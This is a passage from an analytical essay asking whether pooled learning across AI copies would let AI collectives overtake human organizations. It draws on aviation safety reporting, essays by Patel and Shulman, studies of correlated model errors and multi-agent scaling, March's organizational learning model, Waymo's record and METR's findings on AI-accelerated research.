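The lesson had spread within United in at most six weeks. The industry took about 18 months from the near miss to set up a permanent way of sharing such lessons, and acted only after a disaster. Better warning systems took more than twenty years. The first ones measured the distance to the ground directly below the plane, so they gave pilots little time when the ground ahead was rising. Honeywell's version could compare the plane's position with a map, and the company documented 20 cases in which the system saved an airliner during its first five years.

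The reporting system removed the main reasons for keeping quiet. The FAA pays for it and gives people who report some immunity from punishment, but NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collects and analyzes the reports. In its first 20 years, the system processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity. It issued more than 2,500 alerts, about one for every 135 reports, so pilots could learn about the dangerous mishaps without reading about every small one.

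Shared memory could have delivered the United crew's warning to every AI copy within minutes. It would have helped less with the terminology, because people at the FAA already knew about that problem, and fixing it meant getting pilots and controllers to agree on new rules.

### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel argues that copying would free companies from most of these difficulties. He imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. A company like Google could then run a million copies of its best engineer, with all that engineer's skills, judgment and unwritten know-how. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

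Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't read every proposed change to the company's code or answer every customer. Copies of an AI chief executive could do both, and could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what all these copies saw and send out new copies.

Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. An automated firm could copy its culture and methods along with its staff. If some versions did better than others, the best could be the template for the next generation, and companies would begin to evolve somewhat like organisms.

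Patel introduces all this as casual speculation. Even if the humanlike systems he calls AGIs (artificial general intelligences) arrive, he is only "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work."

The case for copying is much stronger than the case for merging. Chatterji and colleagues point out that people and machines both have knowledge that can't be put into words. No one can copy a senior lawyer's instincts, but the equivalent in a model is stored in its weights, which anyone with the file can copy exactly. A company with one very good AI manager could therefore make ten thousand copies of it.

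Patel overstates how well merging works. He writes that the know-how of millions of copies would be perfectly preserved and shared, but in Kozodoi and colleagues' tests, averaging five specialist models kept almost none of what they had gained. Patel also says that mega-Sundar could do better than averaging by reading summaries, exchanging internal states or making precise edits to its weights. Summaries have the same limits as other written notes, and he supports the other two methods only with analogies.

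He also somewhat underrates human firms. They copy their founders' judgment very badly, but they copy their equipment, recipes and routines fairly well. A pizza chain replicated itself across 36 stores in one corner of Pennsylvania, and the car plant staffed a whole new shift with one week's training.

Patel warns that a huge firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with reality, so it still needs profits and losses to test its plans. He also expects shareholders to find an automated firm harder to supervise, because its managers would know everything and the shareholders would know almost nothing. But he expects no conflicts of interest among the firm's AI workers, since they would all pursue the company's goals. That would be a large advantage, though it would come from sharing the same goals rather than from pooling what the copies learn.

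### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman described a similar collective in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), fifteen years before Patel's posts on continual learning. He considers emulations, which are software copies of human brains detailed enough to do human work. He argues that competition would favor superorganisms, his term for groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

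Most of a superorganism's advantages depend on this willingness. A company could save a worker's state at the moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. Members of a superorganism wouldn't object to being deleted, as ordinary people would. A superorganism could also protect a valuable discovery without patents, because none of its members would sell the secret. A government could staff its army and police with copies whose loyalties it had tested, and rival states could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors.

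None of this requires copies to learn from one another, and some of it requires them not to. Shulman worries that copies with different experiences will develop different values, so he proposes replacing each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the saved original. Everything the old copy learned is then lost unless somebody saves it elsewhere. A group that resets its members to keep them loyal therefore gives up some of the benefit of having them learn on the job.

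One of the advantages Shulman describes does come from learning. A superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all and use the best as the template for the next generation. This passes one copy's skills to every successor without diluting them through merging, but it discards whatever the other copies learned. Shulman ties even this advantage to self-sacrifice, because the failed copies have to accept deletion. That willingness matters if the copies are emulated people, but AI developers already abandon checkpoints that fail their tests and don't need a superorganism's loyalty to do it.

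### Human organizations that use AI

A company can employ people and use pooled AI at the same time. The shipping company already has fifty engineers and copies of a model that can read the team's shared notes. If an AI developer sells the same model to everyone, a firm with human employees that uses it can benefit from pooled learning as soon as a fully automated one can.

Such a mixed firm could be quite efficient. Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist at the time, and colleagues explained that companies have long protected their experts' time by sending them only the problems nobody else can solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions." AI copies could take over much of the routine work and pass the exceptions to people. In an economic model by Ide and Talamàs, AI that can work independently raises total output more than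 AI that only assists people, but it also widens the gap between the best-informed workers and the rest.

The mixed firm would still have some of the old problems. An engineer who knows which error record to open first has to write that down, or correct a copy often enough for it to learn, before the knowledge can enter any pool. People also have to read the copies' proposals and decide whether to trust them. An established company has to take staff off current work to redesign its procedures around AI, which, as Chatterji and colleagues note, gives an opening to new firms with no procedures to replace.

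But people also bring knowledge that no pool yet contains. Matsushita's engineers had X-rays of the bread dough and still needed someone to learn by watching the baker work. A fully automated rival would have to get such knowledge through sensors and robots, or buy it from a firm that employed people. In more routine work, such as fixing the dropped connection, both firms' copies could have the answer on the same morning, and the automated firm might be ahead only by the time the other firm's engineer takes to approve the change.

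## Do more copies keep adding knowledge?

The millionth copy of a good engineer can do as much work as the first, but it won't necessarily learn anything the others don't know. If every copy is estimating the same quantity, adding more can stop helping after about a hundred. But a copy added much later may still find something new when useful discoveries are rare and nobody knows where they will turn up.

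### Estimating something common

Suppose the shipping company wants to know how many days it will take to move its order records to a new database. It asks a thousand copies and averages their answers. Some copies guess too high and others too low, and those errors largely cancel. But all the copies learned from the same text. If that text makes this kind of move sound easier than it is, most of them will guess too low, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

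The correlation r measures how closely the copies' errors match. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If a single estimate has a variance (its average squared error) of σ², the average of n estimates has a variance of

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent copies r is 0, and the variance is just σ²/n. Dividing n by the extra factor therefore gives the number of independent copies that would do equally well, which is called the effective sample size:

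n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Even a small correlation between copies' errors limits how much additional copies can add. With r = 0.01, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 91 independent observers and a million copies to about 100, so the last 999,000 copies add only about nine. However many copies the company uses, n_eff never exceeds 1/r, so beyond a certain point the only way to get a better estimate is to find copies whose errors are less alike.

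### Encountering something rare

Now suppose the database library has another fault, which corrupts a record in one session out of a million. If p is the chance that a session meets the fault, the chance that n independent sessions all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the chance that at least one session encounters the fault is about 0.1% for a thousand sessions and 63% for a million. The table compares the two benefits of having more copies, assuming one session per copy.

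| Copies | Equivalent independent observers, if r = 0.01 | Chance that at least one copy meets a one-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | over 99.99% |

By ten thousand copies, the estimate has almost stopped improving, while the search for the rare fault has barely begun.

The millionth copy could still find a fault that the other 999,999 had missed, because there may be a great many rare faults. Suppose the world's software contained a million different faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in any given session. The chance that the millionth session would be the first to meet a particular fault is only about one in 2.7 million, but the average session would meet one fault of some kind. After a million sessions, copies would still have missed about 37% of the faults,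 so the next session would have nearly a one-in-three chance of turning up at least one new fault.

After ten million sessions, only about 45 of those faults would be left. Later copies would then have little to discover unless there were even rarer faults. Many jobs probably do have a few common situations and an enormous number of rare ones. Suppose the second most common situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. Copies would keep meeting new situations, but more and more slowly. The number of different situations they have met would grow roughly with the square root of the number of sessions, so a hundred times as many sessions would uncover ten times as many situations.

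Later discoveries are also useful less often. A fault that wastes an hour of someone's time once in a million sessions is hardly worth recording, but an equally rare fault that wipes a hospital's records is. The case for very large numbers of copies is therefore strongest for rare events that do a lot of damage.

A copy can also encounter a rare fault without the pool learning anything. The copy has to recognize the fault, and the pool has to keep a lesson that may be based on one sighting, since the chance that two or more copies encounter the one-in-a-million fault in a million sessions is only about 26%. A written note can preserve a single sighting, but retraining on usage data or averaging weights would probably lose it.

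### How alike the models' mistakes are

If all the copies misread a rare event in the same way, it doesn't matter how many of them see it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by giving different models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of the 71 models they tested on a large set of multiple-choice questions were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

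Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the tests may explain some of this. If an answer key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes didn't reveal which one. A pool of copies has the same difficulty when one copy has learned something that contradicts the answers all the others give.

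In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the formula for effective sample size to measure the overlap. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tests. That comparison favors people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake made by most people was counted as correct.

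Even r can understate the problem, because it compares models only two at a time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 math problems and found that every model failed on 5.2% of them, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, but all the models also failed on the same 7.9% of a set of programming tasks. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve a problem they all get wrong.

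Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that copies of one model are more alike than models from different companies, as one would expect. They asked up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model the same difficult multiple-choice questions, then let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own. Thirty copies gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent copies. For a larger Qwen model, the limit was even closer to one independent copy.

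Part of that agreement is harmless, because copies that all know the right answer should agree. Math problems without multiple-choice options left more room for difference. Thirty copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' produced about as much variety as six independent copies, and that equivalent number was still rising slowly. When the copies could see each other's answers, it leveled off at about 1.8. Discussion didn't make them noticeably more accurate than rechecking their own work did. Mixing models from three companies raised the limit after discussion to about 2.9.

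All these tests give every model the same question and the same information, whereas copies working for different firms see different information. This matters a great deal for pooled learning, because two copies that would interpret an error record the same way can still bring back different facts if one reads a bank's records and the other a hospital's.

### Adding agents to one task

Agents can also divide a job between them, so they don't all have to answer the same question. Then the results depend heavily on the job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, one kind of team did 70.0%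 worse. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. (That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results.)

Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing, so each team member had less. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) fixed only the time, at six hours, so larger teams used more computing. Their agents, which all ran GPT-5.6 and followed the same instructions, had to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. They chose their own parts of the job and posted facts, failed attempts and finished work where the others could read them.

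| Agents | Average share of tests passed, five programs | Share passed on pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | — |
| 32 | 26.5% | — |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | — | 55.1% |

More agents kept helping, but each one added less. On pandoc, going from one agent to 128 added 17 points, and going from 128 to 1,024 added four more. Larger teams also progressed faster. A team of 128 passed 30% of the pandoc tests within half an hour, while a team of eight took an hour and a half.

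One incident in the experiment resembles the search for a rare fault. Several agents had approved a piece of work for PHP, a programming language. Another agent then found a case in which it failed, so the reviewers withdrew their approval and the original agent fixed it. The extra agent was useful because it tried something the reviewers hadn't.

Zhan and colleagues' setup is in one respect the better comparison for pooled learning across customers. The shipping company and the bank each pay for their own copies anyway, so adding the bank's copies to the pool takes nothing away from the shipping company's. But Zhan and colleagues' agents were all working on one program that had to pass tests, which made their work fairly easy to combine.

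In other experiments the gains ran out sooner. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and Cai, 2026) found that adding copies of one model brought diminishing returns and sometimes made the results worse, and that the best number of copies depended on the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes three explanations from earlier research: agents repeat one another's work, are too similar, and spend more effort on coordination as the group grows.

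A group's organization and variety can matter more than its size. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which 10 to 17 agents bid to take the next step of a task. Agents that helped earned virtual money, and the system could remove those that kept losing it. On math problems, a group built on one Llama model went from 15.9% to 57% after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones.

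### How learning quickly can leave everyone knowing less

Pooling tends to remove whatever variety the copies have. James March, an organizational theorist at Stanford, studied this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He simulated an organization of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world, each coded as +1 or −1. Each person starts with random beliefs, which can be right, wrong or missing. The organization also has official beliefs, which start out blank.

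In every round, people learn from the official beliefs. Where a person disagrees with an official belief, they adopt it with probability p₁. The official beliefs in turn change to match those of the people who are right about more facts than the organization is. If k more of these people disagree with an official belief than agree with it, the organization changes that belief with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)^k

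With p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, for example, the chance of a change is 87.5%. Nobody in the simulation observes the world directly, so every correct belief must come from the random variety in people's starting beliefs.

Eventually everyone agrees with the official beliefs, and learning stops whether those beliefs are right or wrong. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organization reached agreement sooner but ended up knowing less. It learned most when it picked up beliefs quickly from people who were slow to adopt its own. (*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) solved a simpler version mathematically and got results that agreed well with simulation.)

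This happens because an organization can only learn from people who still disagree with it. Suppose a few people are right about a fact and the official belief is wrong. If p₁ is 0.9, nine out of ten of them will probably have given up the correct belief by the next round, perhaps before the organization has learned it, whereas if p₁ is 0.1, most will still hold it several rounds later.

A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefited most from it, so individuals had little reason to learn slowly. Replacing some people with newcomers also helped when the rest learned quickly. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they knew different things.

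Newcomers mattered even more when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each round. Without newcomers, the organization's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone agreed and nobody could notice that the facts had changed. Replacing 10% of the people each round kept the organization's knowledge at a moderate level.

What people copy matters as well as how fast. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms searching for a good combination of 48 yes-or-no decisions. When firms copied the best competitor they could see, diversity fell by 0.140 on the paper's measure. When they chose from a shared collection of practices and checked which would suit them, it fell by 0.060. Forcing every firm to adopt the most popular practice lowered performance. A shared pool therefore doesn't have to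 make AI copies alike, as long as each can judge whether a lesson fits its own job.

### Whether different users keep the copies different

AI copies have a large advantage over the people in March's simulation because they can observe the world. The copy at the shipping company learned about the dropped connection from an error record, not from the pool. If the library's makers shorten the idle limit, some copy will eventually run into the change. Different users and tasks keep supplying information that the pool doesn't contain, so learning can continue after the copies agree.

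But a copy that follows a pooled procedure mainly learns whether that procedure works. Suppose every copy tests the connection before each write, as the note recommends. The test works, so no copy has a reason to look for the library setting that would keep connections open and make the test unnecessary. A copy that had never read the note might have found that setting. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies March's warning to shared AI skills, and notes that agents still reason for themselves when no skill covers the task. Copies therefore have the least room for discovery in the jobs that the pool covers best. Bigger pools also aren't always more useful, since Hu and colleagues got their best results from smaller, consolidated ones.

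March's organization benefited from slow learners, and a developer could seek the same benefit by keeping some copies away from parts of the pool. This would be easier for a developer than for a human manager, because the developer can decide which copies read which notes. But customers who got the less informed copies might reasonably object. Fresh copies are also a poor substitute for March's newcomers, who arrived with random beliefs, because fresh copies of one checkpoint all start with the same beliefs. Running a few copies of a different company's model would probably add more variety.

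Patel, writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, says there are fewer than five prominent AI minds today and that they are quite similar because they learned from roughly the same data. He expects different experience to make them more varied.

The closest evidence for this is modest. Yang and colleagues gave agents different personas, which is a little like giving them different jobs, and let them vote on answers. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 6.3 points on a school math test and a science test. Months of real work could change a model far more than a line of instructions does, but these experiments didn't test that.

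Pooling would work against Patel's prediction. If the shipping company's copy and the bank's copy merged every night, they would start each morning with the same weights and the same blind spots, though they would still see different things during the day. Merging less often would let them develop different ways of interpreting what they see, but each would wait longer for the other's discoveries.

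## Would pooled learning put AI collectives ahead of human organizations?

AI copies that pool everything they learn become more alike. People who share little stay different, but they keep solving problems that a colleague has already solved. Which group does better depends partly on how many different lessons it finds and partly on how many of its members can use each one.

The claim that pooled learning is a threshold combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Pooled learning might be necessary for AI collectives to get ahead of human organizations, or sufficient, or both. The word "threshold" also suggests a jump rather than a gradual rise. And governments or customers can respond only if people outside the AI companies can see it happening.

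### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a thousand people at one company find 800 distinct lessons in a year, and each lesson reaches 5% of their colleagues. The average person can then use

800 × 0.05 = 40 lessons

A thousand AI copies think more alike, so they find only 50 distinct lessons between them. But every lesson reaches every copy, so each copy can use all 50. This puts the copies ahead of the people, although they discovered only a sixteenth as many lessons. They would break even with the people at 40 lessons and fall behind with fewer.

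The people could also catch up by sharing lessons slightly more widely. If each lesson reached 6.25% of colleagues instead of 5%, the average person could use 50 lessons too. With numbers like these, a modest improvement in staff training could matter as much as the whole AI pool.

Adding members helps the copies more than it helps people. Suppose a lesson reaches 5% of a thousand people because the person who finds it works closely with about 50 others. A company of 100,000 people might find 80,000 lessons, but if each lesson still reached only 50 people, the average person could still use only 40. Each lesson a copy finds reaches every other copy. If the number of different lessons grows with the square root of the number of copies, as it did in the earlier example of rare situations, 100,000 copies would find 500 lessons and each could use them all. Even the weaker group, which finds 30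 lessons with a thousand copies, would match the 40 lessons per person at about 1,800 copies.

But a human organization doesn't need everyone to know everything, because people can ask each other. Suppose that when a person lacks a lesson, they manage to find a colleague who has it one time in ten. The average person can then use

800 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 116 lessons

| Group of 1,000 | Distinct lessons found | Share of lessons a member can use | Lessons a member can use |
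|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't ask each other | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| People who find the right colleague one time in ten | 800 | 14.5% | 116 |
| Copies | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Copies that are more alike | 30 | 100% | 30 |

In the experiment at the sales firm, structured meetings raised sales, which suggests that many companies are closer to the first row than they need to be.

The calculation also gives every lesson the same value. The fix for the dropped connection might save the shipping company a few hours a month, while a sound judgment about which port is likely to close could be worth a year's profit. A wrong lesson does harm, which grows with the number of copies that use it.

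A copy may also be unable to act on what it learns. It might learn that a supplier is unreliable but have no authority to cancel the contract. Much of what people at a shipping company learn is about lifting, packing and repairing things, and a copy can't use that knowledge without a robot or a person.

The biggest simplification is treating a thousand copies as one organization. If each copy works for a different human organization, pooled learning makes those organizations more capable instead of creating a competitor to them.

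### Could AI collectives get ahead without it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's 2025 post, he points out how much companies and governments invest in people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and often four years of residency. Many employees in other fields cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Hardly any company has put similar effort into preparing one AI system for one job by building tools, collecting examples and retraining it. Mowshowitz expects that if models stopped improving, more companies would make that effort and redesign work around what the models do well.

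He also disputes Patel's saxophone comparison. A music teacher can't send the same student back to the start of the lesson, but a developer can restart a copy repeatedly, with better notes and new tools each time. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. The skill would then be in the program rather than the model, so this doesn't quite answer Patel. But an employer mainly cares whether the job gets done, and a program is easy to copy.

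Some AI researchers go further and see continual learning as mostly giving a model the right context. Few people have put everything relevant to their job into a form a model can read. A model with frozen weights that could search all of it and reason about it at length might be hard to tell apart from one that had learned on the job. The tests of written memory make this more plausible for knowledge of a workplace than for skills such as working out deadlines.

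AI collectives could also get ahead because each copy becomes more capable, without any pooling between customers. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

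Pooled learning might result from faster research rather than be a separate route to an AI advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that once AI systems program better than any person, they will speed up research on everything else, including learning on the job. He gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel's estimate was 2032. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will be ahead in at least one important field, programming, before pooling works well.

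Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the strongest case that AI needs deployment. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that AI companies lack what their models would need to practice most jobs. Many people have written about negotiating, for instance, but hardly anyone has recorded each step of a real negotiation together with its result. Software is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. In Reed's example, a model that has read a lot of strategy advice for the game Dominion can write more of it, but reading the advice doesn't teach the model to win.

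Reed doubts the common suggestion that AI researchers, human or artificial, could simulate the missing experience. A simulation of a market has to include what customers want, and often nobody knows that until they buy something or refuse to. A model that trained only inside a laboratory would get better at the laboratory's tests. Even in programming, Reed notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Reed applies the same argument to continual learning, since researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

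METR's findings don't refute this, because they mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where Reed would expect a laboratory to do well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

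So pooled learning probably isn't necessary where a computer can check the answer. Copies probably do need to learn from real work when success depends on how customers, patients or negotiators react, but that doesn't always mean pooling across companies. The shipping company might do well enough with a copy that learned only from its own negotiations.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) instead expect the main advantage to come from organization. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe could record grain deliveries without understanding the economy his records helped to run. They expect AI agents to gain in a similar way from roles, division of labor and organized disagreement, much as a court works whoever the judge is.

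None of that requires an agent to remember anything after its task ends. But two of Evans and colleagues' main examples are language and writing, which let people keep and share what others had learned. These examples therefore also give pooling some support.

They also expect the important groups to mix people and AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) likewise suggest that societies of agents may become more capable than any one model, and describe networks that include people. If this happens, the human organizations competing with an AI collective will already have thousands of agents working in them.

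### Would pooling be enough?

Patel expects pooling to give the leading AI company a growing advantage. In his 2026 predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he adds that companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from customers, a rival with a slightly worse model could have used those four months to catch up.

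Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with one company's coding agent and finish it with another's. Once a model has learned a business, switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. Patel expects businesses to anticipate this and resist. He thinks AI companies may respond by offering discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work, and may refuse their best models to customers who don't.

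These arguments are about which AI company would lead the others. A company could win the whole AI market while its model remained worse than a good human team at most jobs. Patel's larger claim depends on pooling producing large absolute gains, and the measured gains from sharing notes have so far been small.

In many kinds of work, results also take a long time to come in. Suppose a contract negotiation takes six weeks. A thousand copies can conduct a thousand negotiations at once and learn a good deal by comparing them. But they can try a new approach, see the result and then build on it only eight or nine times a year, however many copies there are. Human negotiators have the same limit, so the copies could still be ahead, but their lead would build up over years.

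Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues don't think these delays have to be permanent, and they want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster and which rules to change.

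This is a good reason to expect a slower transformation than Patel describes, but it is weaker evidence about who will be ahead. If an AI collective and a human drug company both need three years to test a drug, the one that chose the better drug still wins. Organizational limits put the AI collective at a disadvantage only when they apply to it alone, for example because the law requires a licensed doctor's signature or customers want to deal with a person.

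### A fleet with one driver

Driverless cars come closer than office work to a direct test of pooled learning. Every car in Waymo's fleet runs the same driving software. Waymo's engineers collect data on what the cars encounter, use it to improve the software, then test the new version and send it to the fleet, so the cars don't retrain themselves as they drive. The cars also do physical work and have legal permission to do it, two of the things missing from the break-even calculation.

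Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

That difference is large, but it doesn't show how much pooling contributes. Even a Waymo car that had never received a lesson from another car would have sensors covering every direction and no driver who could be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Waymo also chooses which cities and roads to serve, and comparing its cars with human drivers in similar conditions corrects for only part of that. Uneven reporting probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison, because people often don't report minor crashes, while driverless companies have to report theirs in much more detail.

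The analysis also compares Waymo with individual drivers rather than with an organization. The average includes drunk drivers and newly licensed teenagers, whereas a well-run taxi company would hire better drivers, train them and dismiss the dangerous ones. Waymo is also partly a human organization, since its engineers decide what the software should learn from a near miss. Its record is good evidence that people and machines together can build a driver that is safer than the average person, and that the company can then copy that driver thousands of times.

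The disadvantages of a shared driver became clear in November 2026, when several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

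If a few taxi drivers had done the same thing, their employer could have suspended them and sent the rest to work. Waymo couldn't do that, because the cars that hadn't entered the closure ran the same software as those that had. A good fix would also reach the whole fleet, but somebody has to find it first. Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company had no fix yet for one of the two problems.

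Kapoor and colleagues mention that people resist driverless cars even though they are safer than human drivers. The freeway ban is less simple, because the regulator had a sensible reason to stop every car at once even though the average safety record was very good.

### A jump or a gradual rise?

Pooled learning could be invented suddenly and still take effect gradually. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Patel that the lack of continual learning looks like the kind of limitation that persists until "someone discovers a magic trick". Even after such a discovery, the copies would only be starting to learn from their jobs.

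In his response to Patel, Greenblatt suggests more gradual progress. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and then adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from one example. These are differences of degree, and he says AI systems are improving at both.

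*AI 2027* also describes a gradual transition. In Kokotajlo's description, developers add a round of training on recent experience every week and later every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real jobs. Better methods replace a clumsy one within months. Cursor's five-hour cycle is an early example in one profession, and so far it has produced modest gains.

Whether those gains could start to feed on themselves depends on how strongly quality attracts use, and on how much each additional session teaches. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's quality Q is proportional to the number of different situations its copies have met, which grows with the square root of S, the total number of sessions:

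Q = k√S

Each new session then adds about k²/(2Q) to the model's quality. A better model learns less from each session because it has already met more of what can happen. But it also attracts more use. If the number of sessions per day is proportional to Q^a, where a measures how strongly users respond to quality, the model improves at a rate of

dQ/dt = c · Q^(a − 1)

with c a constant. If a is 1, so that a 10% better model gets 10% more use, quality rises by the same amount each day. If a is 2, it rises by the same percentage each day, which is exponential growth. The percentage itself increases only if a is above 2, so that a 1% better model attracts more than 2% more use. That is the closest this simple model comes to an explosion.

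A new product that has just overtaken its rivals might well attract users that quickly for a while. But the economy contains a limited amount of work. Once copies are doing all they can of it, the number of sessions per day stops growing, and quality then rises only with the square root of time. An explosion could last longer if the model also kept getting better at learning from each session, which would raise k. That would take new research, which Patel claimed would not be needed.

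The model uses a single number for quality, but an AI collective would probably overtake people in different jobs at different times. It might lead in fixing software faults years before it led in negotiating leases. Within any one job, gradual improvement can look like a jump. If employers will replace a team only when the AI is at least as good, a small improvement near that point could change many employers' decisions in the same year.

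### Who would notice?

AI companies can see their own training data, their unreleased models and how customers use their models. Outsiders see much less, even when a company invites them in. METR had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders get, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions.

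Access didn't remove the uncertainty either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's failure to find any bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

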